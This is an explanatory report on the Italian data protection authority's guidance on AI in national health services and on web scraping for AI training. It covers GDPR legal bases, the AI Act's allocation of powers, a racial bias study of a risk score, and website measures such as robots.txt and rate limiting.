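# The Italian data protection authority's guidance on AI in health services and on web scraping for AI training

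## The authority, the law it applies and the force of its guidance

The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante) is Italy's independent data protection authority. Parliament elects its four board members. The Garante's main task is to enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on the use of information about people, and the Italian Privacy Code, which adds national detail. It has also issued two short guidance documents on artificial intelligence, one on the use of AI in national health services and the other on copying web pages to train generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content.

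The health document, the Garante's *Decalogo per la realizzazione di servizi sanitari nazionali* (2023), sets out ten requirements. It is dated September 2023, and the Garante published it on 10 October. It concerns a central system that would process the health data of everyone in the care of the Italian health service, so it is mainly relevant to the ministries and public bodies planning such a system and the officials who would draft the law for it. A hospital buying a single diagnostic tool is a different case, although much of the same law applies. Calvara (2023), in *Cosa pensa il Garante privacy italiano dell'uso dell'Intelligenza artificiale nel settore sanitario*, linked the timing to companies' wish to know the rules before joining publicly funded projects, such as an AI platform for primary care, and to the EU's unfinished AI legislation.

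The second document, the Garante's *Web scraping ed intelligenza artificiale generativa* (2024), is an information note on web scraping, the automated collection and storage of content from web pages. The Garante adopted the scraping note on 20 May 2024 as measure no. 329 and announced it on 30 May. It addresses public and private operators of websites and online platforms who publish personal data and might want to keep AI developers from taking it. The note refers to those "operating" in Italy, while the measure adopting it refers to those "established" there, so a foreign platform with Italian users but no Italian office fits only the first description. The difference matters little because the note creates no duties.

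### The terms of the GDPR

Personal data means any information about an identifiable living person. A teacher's photograph on a school website is personal data, even though the school has made it public. Processing covers almost anything one can do with such data, including collecting, storing, publishing and deleting it.

The controller decides why and how personal data are processed, and is accountable for the processing. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and under its instructions. If a hospital decides to text patients about their appointments, the hospital is the controller and the firm that sends the messages is its processor. The hospital has to formally appoint the firm. The Garante warned in the decalogue that, without this appointment, handing over the data counts as disclosure to an outsider and needs its own legal justification. Scraping usually involves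 two controllers acting separately: the school that publishes the photograph and the AI developer that copies it.

Every controller needs a legal basis to process personal data. Article 6 GDPR lists six, including consent, the performance of a contract, a legal obligation and a task in the public interest. When transparency law requires a town council to post its senior managers' CVs online, the council's basis is a legal obligation. A company that later copies the CVs for its own purposes cannot rely on the council's obligation.

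A private company in that position will often rely on legitimate interest, the ground in Article 6(1)(f). The company must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and weigh that interest against the rights of the people concerned. A shopkeeper who films the entrance to deter thieves can probably pass that test, but one who films the changing rooms cannot, even if the thefts are real. Public authorities may not use this ground for their official tasks, which is partly why it matters so much in the argument over scraping and hardly at all in the planning of a national health service.

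Article 9 GDPR gives stronger protection to special categories of data, such as data on health, ethnicity or political opinion, by barring their processing unless an exception applies. To process a blood test result, for example, a laboratory needs both an exception under Article 9, such as the provision of medical care, and a legal basis under Article 6. When a public body relies on a substantial public interest, Italian law also requires a statute, regulation or general administrative act to specify the data, the permitted operations and the reason for them.

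The accountability principle in Article 5(2) of the GDPR puts the burden of proof on the controller. For example, an employer that keeps rejected job applications for two years must be able to show why it needs them for that long. A controller that has not documented its good practice will find it hard to defend in an inspection.

Where processing is likely to create a high risk to people, Article 35 requires the controller to write an impact assessment before starting, analysing the risks and the measures that would reduce them. A region that wants software to rank all its residents by their chance of developing diabetes would have to write one. If the risk would remain high after every safeguard, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the authority before processing begins.

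Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by software alone if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way, such as an online lender's automatic refusal of a loan. There are exceptions where the automated decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent, but they are narrower for health data. The rule can still apply when a person signs off at the end. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on it. The reasoning seems to extend to a risk score that a doctor or health official routinely follows, though the case was about credit.

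### What guidance can compel

The Garante's strongest powers apply to particular controllers. After an investigation, it can order a controller to change, limit or stop its processing. For the most serious breaches, it can impose a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also fine public bodies. Whoever receives an order or a fine must comply or challenge it in court. In the best-known case, the Garante halted ChatGPT's processing of Italian users' data on 30 March 2023. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after its developer, OpenAI, had made changes. Business24 (2024) recalled this intervention and another early one against a chatbot, the companion app Replika.

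A formal opinion on a bill is addressed to the legislator. Under Article 36(4) GDPR, the government must consult the Garante while it prepares a law or regulation on the processing of personal data, but it does not have to follow the advice. Some of this advice is quite technical. In its opinion of 2 August 2024 on the government's AI bill, for example, the Garante suggested that the bill refer to the EU's definition of "data" in a way that tracked later amendments, instead of copying the current wording.

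Guidance does not decide a case and is not addressed to any one party. Nobody can be fined merely for ignoring the scraping note. The Garante's measure no. 329 (2024), which adopted the note, rests on Article 57(1)(b) GDPR, the task of raising public awareness of risks, rules and rights. The Garante chose the lighter instrument, since the Italian Privacy Code also lets it adopt guidelines on how to apply the GDPR's principles, by sector where necessary. The note was published in the official gazette as the Garante's *Nota informativa in materia di web scraping* (2024), which publicized it but gave it no extra force.

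The Garante states explicitly in the measure that the suggested steps are not obligations for complying with the GDPR. DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2024), a law firm's newsletter, described the advice as "advisory and not mandatory" and as a useful benchmark. That is right for each individual step, but it may reassure operators too much. In the same passage of the measure, the Garante wrote that operators will have to assess whether to adopt the steps, in light of the state of the art, the cost (especially for small firms) and the nature and purposes of their processing. The GDPR uses nearly the same test for the security measures that every controller must take. The Garante also recalled that operators remain bound by the principles of purpose limitation, data minimisation, and integrity and confidentiality. An operator can therefore reject a step for good reasons, but one that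 has never considered the steps has no reasons to show and is in a weak position under the accountability principle.

The Garante also stated in the note that AI developers who scrape data must still meet all their GDPR duties where they are controllers, above all the duty to find a suitable legal basis. It did not decide in the note whether any such basis exists for AI training.

The decalogue has no comparable disclaimer, and most of it is already binding because it restates the GDPR, the Privacy Code or the case law of Italy's highest administrative court. For example, the Garante wrote that an impact assessment must come before a national AI health system, which Article 35 of the GDPR already requires. Other passages go further than the law they rest on. The Garante listed publication of the impact assessment, at least in extract, among the measures to implement, but the GDPR contains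 no general duty to publish one, and the footnote cites one of the Garante's own earlier decisions. The Garante also wrote that it would be "opportune" to prefer suppliers who have assessed their products before selling them, which is plainly a recommendation. A ministry therefore has to trace each requirement back to its source. Breaching a requirement based on an article of the GDPR can lead to an order or a fine, while a requirement that rests only on the Garante's view is a good indication of what the authority will ask for when it reviews the project.

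### The European Data Protection Board

The GDPR set up the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) to keep national authorities from interpreting the regulation in different ways. Through the Board, the EU's national data protection authorities, including the Garante, agree on common positions. The EDPB issues several kinds of text, whose force varies considerably.

Guidelines explain how the Board interprets a part of the GDPR. The Board can write them on its own initiative, and it commonly publishes a draft for comment before finalizing them. They do not bind companies or courts, but the authorities that enforce the law wrote them and tend to apply them. For example, the Garante cited the Board's guidelines in the decalogue's footnotes on the roles of controller and processor and on data protection by design.

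Under Article 64(2), any national authority, the Board's chair or the European Commission may ask the Board for an opinion on a matter of general application or one with effects in more than one member state. The Board adopts the opinion by simple majority within eight weeks, which it can extend by six. The opinion does not bind companies either, but it puts pressure on the authorities, because if one of them does not follow it, another authority concerned or the Commission can bring the matter back to the Board for a binding decision.

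A binding decision under Article 65 mostly resolves a dispute between authorities over a specific cross-border case, and the authority in charge of the case must follow it. The Board normally adopts such decisions by a two-thirds majority. In December 2022, for instance, it rejected the Irish authority's draft view that Meta could rely on its contract with users as the legal basis for personalised advertising on Facebook and Instagram. The Irish authority issued final decisions in line with the Board's on 31 December. On AI training, the Board has issued no binding decision, only an Article 64(2) opinion on AI models in December 2024 and draft guidelines on scraping in July 2026.

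### The Garante's place under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, applies alongside the GDPR and regulates AI systems as products. Each member state has to name market surveillance authorities, which check systems on the market and can act against those that break the rules. The Garante wanted a large part in this. Calvara had already read the decalogue as a barely hidden bid to lead regulation of the sector, and Business24 reported that in July 2024 the Garante told the government that governing AI was the Garante's job.

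Italy's AI law of September 2025, published as Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), instead made two government agencies the national AI authorities: AgID, the agency for digital administration, and ACN, the cybersecurity agency. It left the details to a decree. The cabinet gave preliminary approval to a draft on 10 June 2026 and sent it to Parliament on 3 July, according to the covering letter to the Consiglio dei ministri's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026). The draft made ACN the general market surveillance authority and gave the Garante only the systems in Article 74(8) of the AI Act. These are high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes, along with biometric systems that serve such purposes.

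The Garante approved the draft on 14 July, subject to four conditions, and announced this on 29 July in its *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026). The draft let AgID, ACN and the financial regulators issue guidelines and good practices under the AI Act, and the Garante asked for the same power in its own field. It also asked for a reference to its existing procedure for fines, for clarity on whether the state would be liable for the conformity assessments that the Garante must carry out on certain systems, and for a seat in the national AI testing scheme whenever a project involves personal data. It added that its funding was already insufficient for its tasks, including the new ones.

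Legislative Decree 179 of 7 October 2026 appeared in the official gazette the next day and took effect on 23 October, according to Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act*. The decree keeps the draft's division of powers, giving ACN the general role and confining the Garante to Article 74(8).

Neither of the Garante's two guidance documents falls within that role. Software that sorts emergency patients can count as high-risk under the AI Act, but it is not on the Article 74(8) list, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises the general-purpose models that developers train on scraped pages. The Garante interprets the Act to mean that it should at least be among the authorities for fundamental rights, which can access documentation on high-risk systems. Its power to issue orders and fines to hospitals and websites still comes from the GDPR. Ecoseven's *AI Act e Digital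 Omnibus* (2026) reported that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, so even the new role will give the Garante little to do at first.

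## Planning a national health service that uses AI

Suppose the Ministry of Health wants software that scores everyone registered with the health service for their risk of serious illness over the next two years. Family doctors would see the scores and call in the patients who score highest. Such a tool is close to what the Garante had in mind in the decalogue. The ministry would deal with the ten points in a different order from the printed one, starting with the law (points 1 and 3), then the design (2, 5, 6 and 7), and finally use on patients (4, 8, 9 and 10).

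### The law and the controller

In point 1, the Garante placed such a system under the exception for substantial public interest in Article 9(2)(g) GDPR. Article 2-sexies of the Italian Privacy Code then requires an act that specifies the data, the operations and the safeguards. For the ranking tool, the act might let the ministry combine five years of diagnoses, prescriptions and hospital admissions, compute a score and show it only to the patient's own doctor. A clause authorising "innovative digital tools for prevention" would be too vague.

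The Garante added, citing Article 22(4) GDPR, that public bodies may use profiling and automated decisions in the public interest only where national law expressly allows it. This is a strict reading, because a decision is arguably not automated if a doctor checks the score before phoning the patient. But the Garante had already taken a similar line in enforcement. The closest real case to the invented tool is from December 2022, when the Garante fined three local health authorities in Friuli Venezia Giulia €55,000 each for running algorithms over patients' records to classify their risk of complications from Covid-19. The authorities had no adequate legal basis, had not informed the patients and had not written an impact assessment. The Garante also ordered them to delete the results.

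The law should also settle who the controller is. Under point 3, a body does not become the controller just because it runs a project that needs the data, so a research agency that builds the ranking tool gains no right to the records. Several bodies may want access for different purposes, and each purpose needs its own legal ground. For example, a doctor would use the scores to treat patients, while a region would use them to plan hospital beds. The ministry can hire a software company as its processor if it chooses the company for its expertise, reliability and security, limits the company's tasks and gives it specific instructions. The Garante drew on the EDPB's Guidelines 07/2020 on controllers and processors for this part.

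### Designing the tool

The impact assessment has to be national because, as the Garante reasoned in point 5, nobody could judge from twenty regional assessments whether the safeguards were adequate overall and the same everywhere. The assessment should cover outdated or mismatched records, withdrawal of consent where the original collection relied on it, re-identification of patients through linked databases, and use of the data for incompatible purposes. It also needs to be revised regularly.

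Point 2 requires data protection by design and by default, so the ministry must build safeguards into the system from the start. For example, the doctor's screen might show only that doctor's patients and hide a psychiatric diagnosis that contributed to the score. The Garante wanted measures that protect people in practice and cited the EDPB's Guidelines 4/2019. The footnote gives the date of the consultation draft, 13 November 2019, but a ministry should use the final version, which the EDPB adopted in October 2020.

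Point 6 requires the data to be accurate and current. This is hard because clinicians write records for treatment and later correct them. If a hospital enters a suspected tumour in March and rules it out in April, a tool using the March copy will give the patient the wrong score. The Garante also wanted each characteristic and group to appear in the data as it does in the population. Small minorities could still have too few records for reliable scores, so the ministry should also compare error rates between groups.

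Point 7 requires the ministry to document the logic of the algorithm, the metrics used to train and evaluate it, the checks for bias and any corrections. The ministry must also be able to verify afterwards what each authorised user did. The measures against the risks of AI belong in the legal basis itself or in a technical annex. An annex seems better, since the ministry will want to improve the model without going back to Parliament.

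### The American risk score

The Garante illustrated how bias arises with an American case that closely resembles the ranking tool. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a commercial score that hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The study compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital. The software predicted each patient's future medical costs, which its makers treated as a measure of how much care the patient would need.

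The software did not use race as an input. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally ill white patients, partly because they had poorer access to care, so the software gave them lower scores. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients (4.8 against 3.8). The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they trained a model to predict a mix of health and cost instead of cost alone, the bias fell by 84%.

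The Garante described the cause correctly but got the scale wrong. It wrote that the system had estimated the risk of over 200 million Americans. In the paper, roughly 200 million is an industry estimate of the number of people covered each year by all tools of this kind. FIMMG, the federation of Italian family doctors, repeated the mistake in its summary of the decalogue. The Garante also wrote that the patients were denied adequate care, but the study concerned places on an additional programme.

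The Garante concluded from the case that data quality is indispensable. However, accurate and up-to-date spending figures would have produced the same result, because the problem was that the software predicted cost rather than illness. Following point 6 would therefore not have revealed this problem. Following point 7 might have, since anyone reading that the training metric was cost could have asked whether cost is a fair measure of illness. The Italian ministry should ask the same question. A patient in a remote valley who gives up on distant appointments costs the health service less than an equally ill patient in Milan, so a score based on spending would give the patient in Milan priority.

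### Using the scores on patients

The three principles in point 4 come from disputes about teachers' jobs. Under a 2015 school reform, the education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts across Italy. Some were sent far from home, and nobody could explain why to them. In ruling no. 2270 of April 2019, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, accepted that public bodies may use algorithms but held that the people affected and the courts must be able to find out how the algorithms work. In ruling no. 8472 of December 2019, it set out the three principles that the Garante later adopted. The Garante also cited rulings nos. 8473 and 8474 of 2019, 881 of 2020 and 1206 of 2021. As Calvara pointed out, the principles are now also in Article 30 of the Public Contracts Code.

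Under the principle of knowability, patients have the right to know that the ranking exists and to receive meaningful information about its logic. Non-exclusivity requires that a human be able to check, confirm or reject the result. Non-discrimination means using reliable systems, testing them periodically and correcting the sources of error. Knowability is probably the hardest principle to carry over from schools to health. The teachers' algorithm applied fixed rules that a judge could read, but a model trained on millions of records may have no rules that anyone could state briefly.

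Point 8 sets out tasks based on these principles. The ministry should run information campaigns, consult patients during the impact assessment and tell them whether it is using their data to train the system or to apply it. It should also tell them whether their doctor is obliged to use AI and what the diagnostic and therapeutic advantages are. The list does not include the error rate, so a leaflet could cover everything on it and still give patients too favourable a view of the system.

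The Garante also wanted AI processing for purposes of care to start only when a health professional expressly requests it. This suits software that a doctor consults about the patient in the room, but not the ranking tool, which is meant to find people who have not come to the doctor. The ministry could let each doctor switch on the ranking for their own patients, but the patients of doctors who declined would get no early warning, a drawback the Garante did not discuss.

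Professional liability also needs rules, both for doctors who follow a score and for those who ignore it. In point 10 the Garante also warned about conflicts of interest, because a doctor who gains or loses administratively by using AI might not choose freely. An example would be a regional bonus for every high-scoring patient called in. The same point gives ethics a role in interpreting the law, so the ministry should reject a lawful and feasible option if it would in substance discriminate or harm human dignity. This principle seems hard to enforce on its own.

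### Human oversight in practice

The Garante took the idea that human oversight should be highly qualified from Joint Opinion 5/2021 on the draft AI Act, issued by the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the authority for the EU's own institutions. But in point 9 of its guidance, the Garante placed that oversight mainly in the training of the algorithm, where health professionals should keep a central role. Point 4 requires someone who can overrule the result when the algorithm is in use, but the Garante did not explain how to tell whether that person really exercises judgement.

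Even doctors trained in AI may be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. One group received sound suggestions throughout, while the other received suggestions with deliberate errors in three cases. The average score for diagnostic reasoning was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

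The trial was small, used no real patients and tested a chatbot, so the size of the effect may not be the same for a risk score. But the doctors had recent training and were free to reject the advice, and they still accepted errors. A ministry that wants real oversight could take two steps that are not in the decalogue: record how often doctors depart from the ranking, and occasionally test them with cases where the score is known to be wrong.

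### Reception and reach

Lawyers saw the decalogue as a practical summary of existing law. Calvara called it a very useful guide, but stressed that the greatest obstacle to AI in health is the difficulty of collecting and processing patients' data. The law firm Covington, on its blog Inside Privacy, considered it relevant to AI in health care more broadly. FIMMG summarised it for family doctors without taking a position.

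Covington's view is right for much of the design advice. A hospital buying software to read X-rays also needs accurate data, a check for bias and, in most cases, an impact assessment. But it can usually rely on the GDPR's exception for medical care, so it does not need a dedicated statute for each product, and the demand for one national assessment makes no sense for a single hospital. The decalogue is even less help to a doctor who pastes a patient's history into a chatbot, because it has no advice on choosing or configuring one.

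### The AI law of 2025

The government's AI bill was the first chance to provide the legal basis required by point 1. In opinion no. 477, published as *Parere su uno schema di disegno di legge* (2024), the Garante supported the bill's aims but found the health articles incomplete. It wanted a reference to the AI Act's stricter conditions for using special categories of data, including a preference for synthetic or anonymous data and limits on transfer and storage. It also found the article on research too imprecise to justify data processing, and objected to letting researchers inform patients through a general notice on a website.

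The Garante had two further objections to the bill's plan for a national AI platform under AGENAS, the national agency for regional health services. The bill let AGENAS specify the types of data and the processing operations in its own measure, but the Garante wanted them set by a regulation or at least a ministerial decree. It also doubted that AGENAS should be the data controller, since the agency is an instrument of the ministry, which holds the actual power to decide.

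Parliament passed the bill as Law 132 of 23 September 2025. Article 7 writes several of the decalogue's ideas into law: AI may not select patients for care by discriminatory criteria, patients have a right to know when AI is in use, and the decision always stays with the doctor. Article 10 creates the platform, keeps AGENAS as controller and still lets it define the data and operations itself, after consulting the Garante and others. The article also provides for ministerial decrees on other AI tools that support care, prevention or health planning.

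The law therefore supplies only part of what point 1 requires. It names a purpose and a responsible body, but leaves the data and the operations to later acts. Article 2-sexies accepts general administrative acts, so a detailed one could fill the gap, although the Garante would have preferred a stronger measure. The ranking tool would need such an act in any case, because the Garante insists on an express provision for profiling. The law does not expressly mention scoring every resident, although the platform's task of helping professionals take charge of the population could be read to include it.

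### The AGENAS platform

The platform now exists under the name MIA, short for medicine and artificial intelligence. According to Bartoloni's *Artificial intelligence lands in family doctors' offices*, a doctor types a question, the system searches a validated collection of guidelines, protocols and scientific literature, and a language model composes an answer from what it finds. BV Tech won the €8.3 million tender. MIA covers basic diagnosis, chronic illness and prevention. It fits the Garante's rule on activation well because it answers only when a doctor asks.

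The AI platform for primary care is much less ambitious than the ranking tool, partly because of data protection law. *Una piattaforma di Intelligenza Artificiale a supporto dell'assistenza primaria* (Broccolo, Guerra and colleagues, 2025), a Bocconi University study, reported that restrictions on personal data limit the platform to consulting its document collection. Its planned functions include identifying early which chronic patients are likely to get worse, which would be hard to do without their records.

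The trial agreement is similarly cautious and covers only the personal data of the participating doctors, according to Regione Piemonte's *Deliberazione della Giunta Regionale 29 dicembre 2025, n. 15-2114* (2025). Any later use of patients' health data would need separate measures and impact assessments. But the region noted that AGENAS handles whatever clinical content the platform uses. This matters because doctors can easily include details that could identify a patient in a free-text question, and MIA also accepts dictation.

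The trial is running late in places. AGENAS planned for at least 1,500 doctors to test MIA during 2026 and for 3,000 more to join in 2027. In Umbria, the first training session, attended by about 60 doctors, was not until 16 September 2026, according to Umbria 24's *Sanità, in Umbria la sperimentazione della piattaforma di intelligenza artificiale 'Mia'* (2026). Libertà's *L'intelligenza artificiale entra in ambulatorio* (2026) reported that eight doctors in Piacenza will take part for 18 months from January 2027, and that the platform will receive no data identifying patients.

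Doctors are open to the platform but uneasy about it. Broccolo and colleagues interviewed 21 family doctors between March and June 2025, most of whom had leading roles in unions and scientific societies. The doctors hoped to save time on paperwork, but some feared a loss of clinical reasoning, and one warned that "cognitive atrophy" was imminent. Some would always tell patients they were using it, some worried that doing so would arouse suspicion, and many would decide case by case. Doctors have had less discretion over this since Law 132 took effect, because patients have a right to know.

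### Coded records and uploaded reports

Removing names does not make health data anonymous. On 23 September 2026 the Garante fined IQVIA Solutions Italy €7 million over a database on a million patients of 800 family doctors, imgpress' *Dati sanitari* (2026) reported. The company used the database for studies, some for drug manufacturers. Each patient had a code that let the company follow them over time, and the database also held their year of birth, diagnoses, prescriptions and location data. IQVIA argued that the data were anonymous, but the Garante found that it could single out patients and re-identify them by reasonable means. The Garante also found that the company had no suitable legal basis and had done no impact assessment. IQVIA has reserved the right to appeal, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026).

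This case concerned a research database rather than AI, but a developer training the ranking tool would want the same kind of record, with a code linking each patient's history over many years. A ministry that called such records anonymous to avoid points 1 and 5 would be making the argument that the Garante has just rejected.

On 30 July 2025 the Garante also warned about patients' growing habit of uploading test results, X-rays and other medical reports to general chatbots for interpretation. It was concerned about wrong answers from products not designed for medicine and about people losing control of their health data. It advised users to check the privacy notice to see whether the provider deletes the reports or keeps them to train its models, and it stressed the need for a qualified human between the software and the patient.

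## Deciding whether and how to keep AI scrapers off a website

Data protection authorities usually respond to scraping by pursuing the company that collects the data. The Garante had done this too, ruling against Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, and Trovanumeri, an online phone directory. In the scraping note, the Garante instead addressed the operators of the websites the data come from. A newspaper or town council that puts names online can make its pages easier or harder for bots (programs that visit websites automatically) to copy.

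The note resulted from an inquiry that the Garante announced in November 2023. Hogan Lovells' *The Italian Data Protection Authority launches public consultation on webscraping* described it as a consultation of website operators established in Italy or offering services there. Trevisan & Cuonzo's *Italian Privacy Authority Launches Investigation Into Online Data Collection For AI Training* (2023) presented it as a check on whether websites had adequate security. The Garante formally opened the inquiry on 21 December. Its *Avviso di indagine conoscitiva in materia di «webscraping»*, the January 2024 notice in the official gazette, gave trade associations, consumer groups, academics and anyone else concerned 60 days to comment. The Garante took the contributions into account in the note but did not name the contributors.

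### Whether to block at all

The Garante left this decision to each operator, case by case, but the note contains the questions an operator needs to answer. A sensible first question is why the operator published the data and on what legal basis. The Garante's examples include transparency duties, public tenders, news reporting and a contract with the people concerned.

The operator then has to judge whether AI training is incompatible with that purpose. In its *Provvedimento del 20 maggio 2024* (2024), which adopted the note, the Garante observed that people normally publish personal data for purposes other than building open databases for AI training. But a different purpose can still be compatible, and the Garante offered no test. An operator could borrow the factors in Article 6(4) GDPR, which controllers use to decide whether they can reuse their own data: the link between the two purposes,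 the context, the sensitivity of the data, the likely consequences and the safeguards. A patients' forum where members describe their illnesses would have a strong case for blocking scrapers, stronger than that of a consultant who posts a professional profile in order to be found.

Some operators have less choice because the law requires them to keep data open. The Garante stated in the measure that Legislative Decree 33/2013 on transparency and Legislative Decree 36/2006 on the reuse of public sector information continue to apply. These decrees mainly affect public bodies and can rule out anti-scraping steps that would be sensible for a private company.

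Finally, the operator should consider the drawbacks of blocking scrapers, which may be enough to decide the question for a small firm. The Garante mentioned the cost of implementation but not the possible loss of visibility. For example, if a tourist office blocks certain bots, AI assistants might stop using its pages when people ask where to stay.

### The separate duty of security

None of this affects Article 32 GDPR, which requires every controller to keep its systems secure. The Garante's note excludes "malicious" scraping that exploits weaknesses in a poorly protected system. If a resident can see a neighbour's tax bill on the council's website by changing a number in the page address, the council must fix this whether or not AI developers scrape the site.

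The Garante illustrated the duty with an Irish decision of November 2022 against Meta. Between May 2018 and September 2019, outsiders had collected data on about 533 million Facebook users through Facebook's search tool and the contact importers of Messenger and Instagram, which help people find acquaintances. The Irish authority fined Meta €265 million. The Garante had issued a general warning that anyone who processed the leaked data would be breaking the GDPR.

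The Meta example fits Article 32 less well than the Garante suggested. The Irish authority found breaches of Article 25, on data protection by design and by default, because of how Meta had designed and configured the tools. An operator therefore cannot assume that measures against scraping are optional whenever its site has no security flaw. The design of a search function that lets strangers look up members in bulk may itself be unlawful.

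Commentators have also blurred the distinction. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen and Balboni, Bolognini and colleagues (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, both called the note's suggestions "security measures". The confusion probably comes from the Garante's inquiry, since the original call (reproduced in Privacy Academy's *Cittadini digitali e webscraping*) asked for comments on "security measures" against scraping. By May 2024 the Garante was describing them as precautions that each operator could choose to take.

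### The four measures

**Registered-access areas** require visitors to create an account to see the data, so an ordinary crawler can't get past the login page. This is the most effective of the four measures because it takes the data out of public view. But the operator must then collect and protect data about its visitors, and the Garante warned against asking for more than necessary. It cited a Finnish decision against an online shop that made customers open an account for a single purchase. Registration also doesn't stop account holders from copying what they see, and it is unsuitable for information meant to be public.

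A website operator can forbid scraping in its terms of service and sue for breach of contract if someone ignores the ban. The Garante gave the example of YouTube, which prohibits automated access except with written permission or by public search engines that follow its robots.txt file. Such a clause costs little to write, but suing a foreign AI company is expensive, and the operator must first find out who copied the pages. There may also be no contract to enforce, because a bot that opens a public page has not accepted the terms. The clause is likely to be stronger when users agree to it during registration.

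A website operator can monitor the requests that reach its server and respond to unusual traffic, including by limiting request rates. The Garante described rate limiting as accepting only requests from certain IP addresses, the numbers that identify connections to the internet. That is an allowlist, which would shut out most of the public. Rate limiting usually means capping the number of requests from one address in a given period. It is cheap on many hosting services and also protects the site from overload, but a strict limit can block a school or office where many people share an address.

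Monitoring works best on large sites. A bot can copy a village sports club's website in a few hundred requests, which may not look unusual. Automated visits are also normal. The Garante cited figures from the security company Imperva showing that bots generated 49.6% of internet traffic in 2023, up from 43% ten years earlier.

**Action on bots.** The Garante listed five techniques, which vary considerably in usefulness:

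- A CAPTCHA asks the visitor to complete a task meant to be possible only for humans. The Garante wrote that this prevents bots from operating, which is too optimistic now that software can solve many of the common puzzles. It also annoys visitors and can exclude people with disabilities.
- Changing the HTML, the code that structures a page, disrupts bots that look for a particular item in a particular place, such as a price. It probably does little against AI training, where the developer mostly wants the text itself. It also requires regular work from a web developer.
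- Placing text in images hides a phone number or email address from bots that read only the page's code. The Garante acknowledged that text recognition can recover it and that visitors can no longer copy it. A more serious problem is that blind visitors' screen readers cannot read it either, unless the operator adds a text description, which puts the information back in the code.
- Log-based blocking means checking the server's records for unwanted bots and refusing their requests. Unlike robots.txt, it does not depend on the bot's cooperation once the operator has identified it. But bots identify themselves by a name that they supply, the user agent, and the Garante noted that this can be missing or false.
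- Editing robots.txt is the cheapest technique and the one the Garante discussed at greatest length.

### What a robots.txt file does

A website keeps its robots.txt file at the top level of its address. A well-behaved crawler reads the file before fetching anything else and looks for rules under its own name. The following file asks three AI-related agents to stay away from the whole site:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
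User-agent: Google-Extended
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

The slash stands for every page. An operator who wants to exclude only a staff directory could write `Disallow: /staff/` instead. A subdomain, such as one for a library catalogue, needs its own file. The file must be named exactly "robots.txt". The Garante repeatedly wrote "robot.txt" in the note, but crawlers would ignore a file with that name.

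GPTBot is OpenAI's crawler for training data. CCBot belongs to Common Crawl, an American non-profit whose archive many AI developers use. Google-Extended is a label that Google checks before using pages for its AI models, although the Garante listed it as a bot. Google's ordinary crawlers still fetch the pages, so an operator will never find Google-Extended in its logs. As the Garante correctly noted, excluding Google-Extended does not affect a site's place in Google's search results.

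The robots.txt file does not apply to crawlers it does not name, including the agents OpenAI uses for search and for opening pages at a user's request. It does not remove copies that developers or Common Crawl have already made. It also does not cover copies on other websites, so a photograph that a local newspaper has reprinted remains available there. Because anyone can read robots.txt, operators should not use it to list pages they want to keep secret.

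The Garante gave three reasons why the Robots Exclusion Protocol (robots.txt) has limited effect, two of which need correcting. One was that the protocol is not a recognised standard, so compliance depends on an ethical commitment by scrapers. However, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, had published it in September 2022 as RFC 9309, a proposed standard. The Garante's conclusion about compliance still holds, because RFC 9309 states that the protocol's rules are not a form of access authorisation.

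The Garante's guidance also gave Anthropic's ClaudeBot as an example of a bot whose developer had not disclosed its purpose or technical details. Anthropic's documentation now says that ClaudeBot collects material that may be used for training and that it respects robots.txt. An operator who copies the Garante's examples should therefore add ClaudeBot to robots.txt and check the list from time to time.

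Blocking an AI developer's own crawler does not stop the developer from taking a site's data from archives built by other bots, which may collect data for several purposes. The Garante named Common Crawl, Hugging Face and the German non-profit LAION as sources of such datasets.

### How far crawlers comply

Measurements from 2025 suggest that bots follow robots.txt inconsistently. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim and colleagues (2025) used their own university's web logs to study 130 self-declared bots over 40 days, changing the robots.txt instructions during the study. Bots were less likely to comply with stricter instructions, and some types, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file at all. One university's websites may not be typical, but the experiment shows how the same bots reacted to different rules.

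TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms for access, reported that AI bots ignored robots.txt in about 13% of their requests to the sites it monitors in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% in the last quarter of 2024. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem, and its customers are mainly publishers that attract a lot of scraping. Even by its figures, most requests did not violate robots.txt. The file is therefore worth the few minutes it takes to set up, but it is not a reliable way to protect data whose copying would cause real harm.

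### A town council's website

A council might publish one set of pages naming the winners of its contracts and another showing its staff with photographs. Company names are not personal data, but the name of a self-employed architect or plumber is.

The law requires the council to publish the awards. Under Legislative Decree 33/2013, everyone can access such information without identifying themselves, and public bodies may not use technical means to keep search engines out of the transparency section of their websites. The council therefore cannot require a login. A CAPTCHA would obstruct the same access, and putting the text in images would conflict with the duty to publish in an open format.

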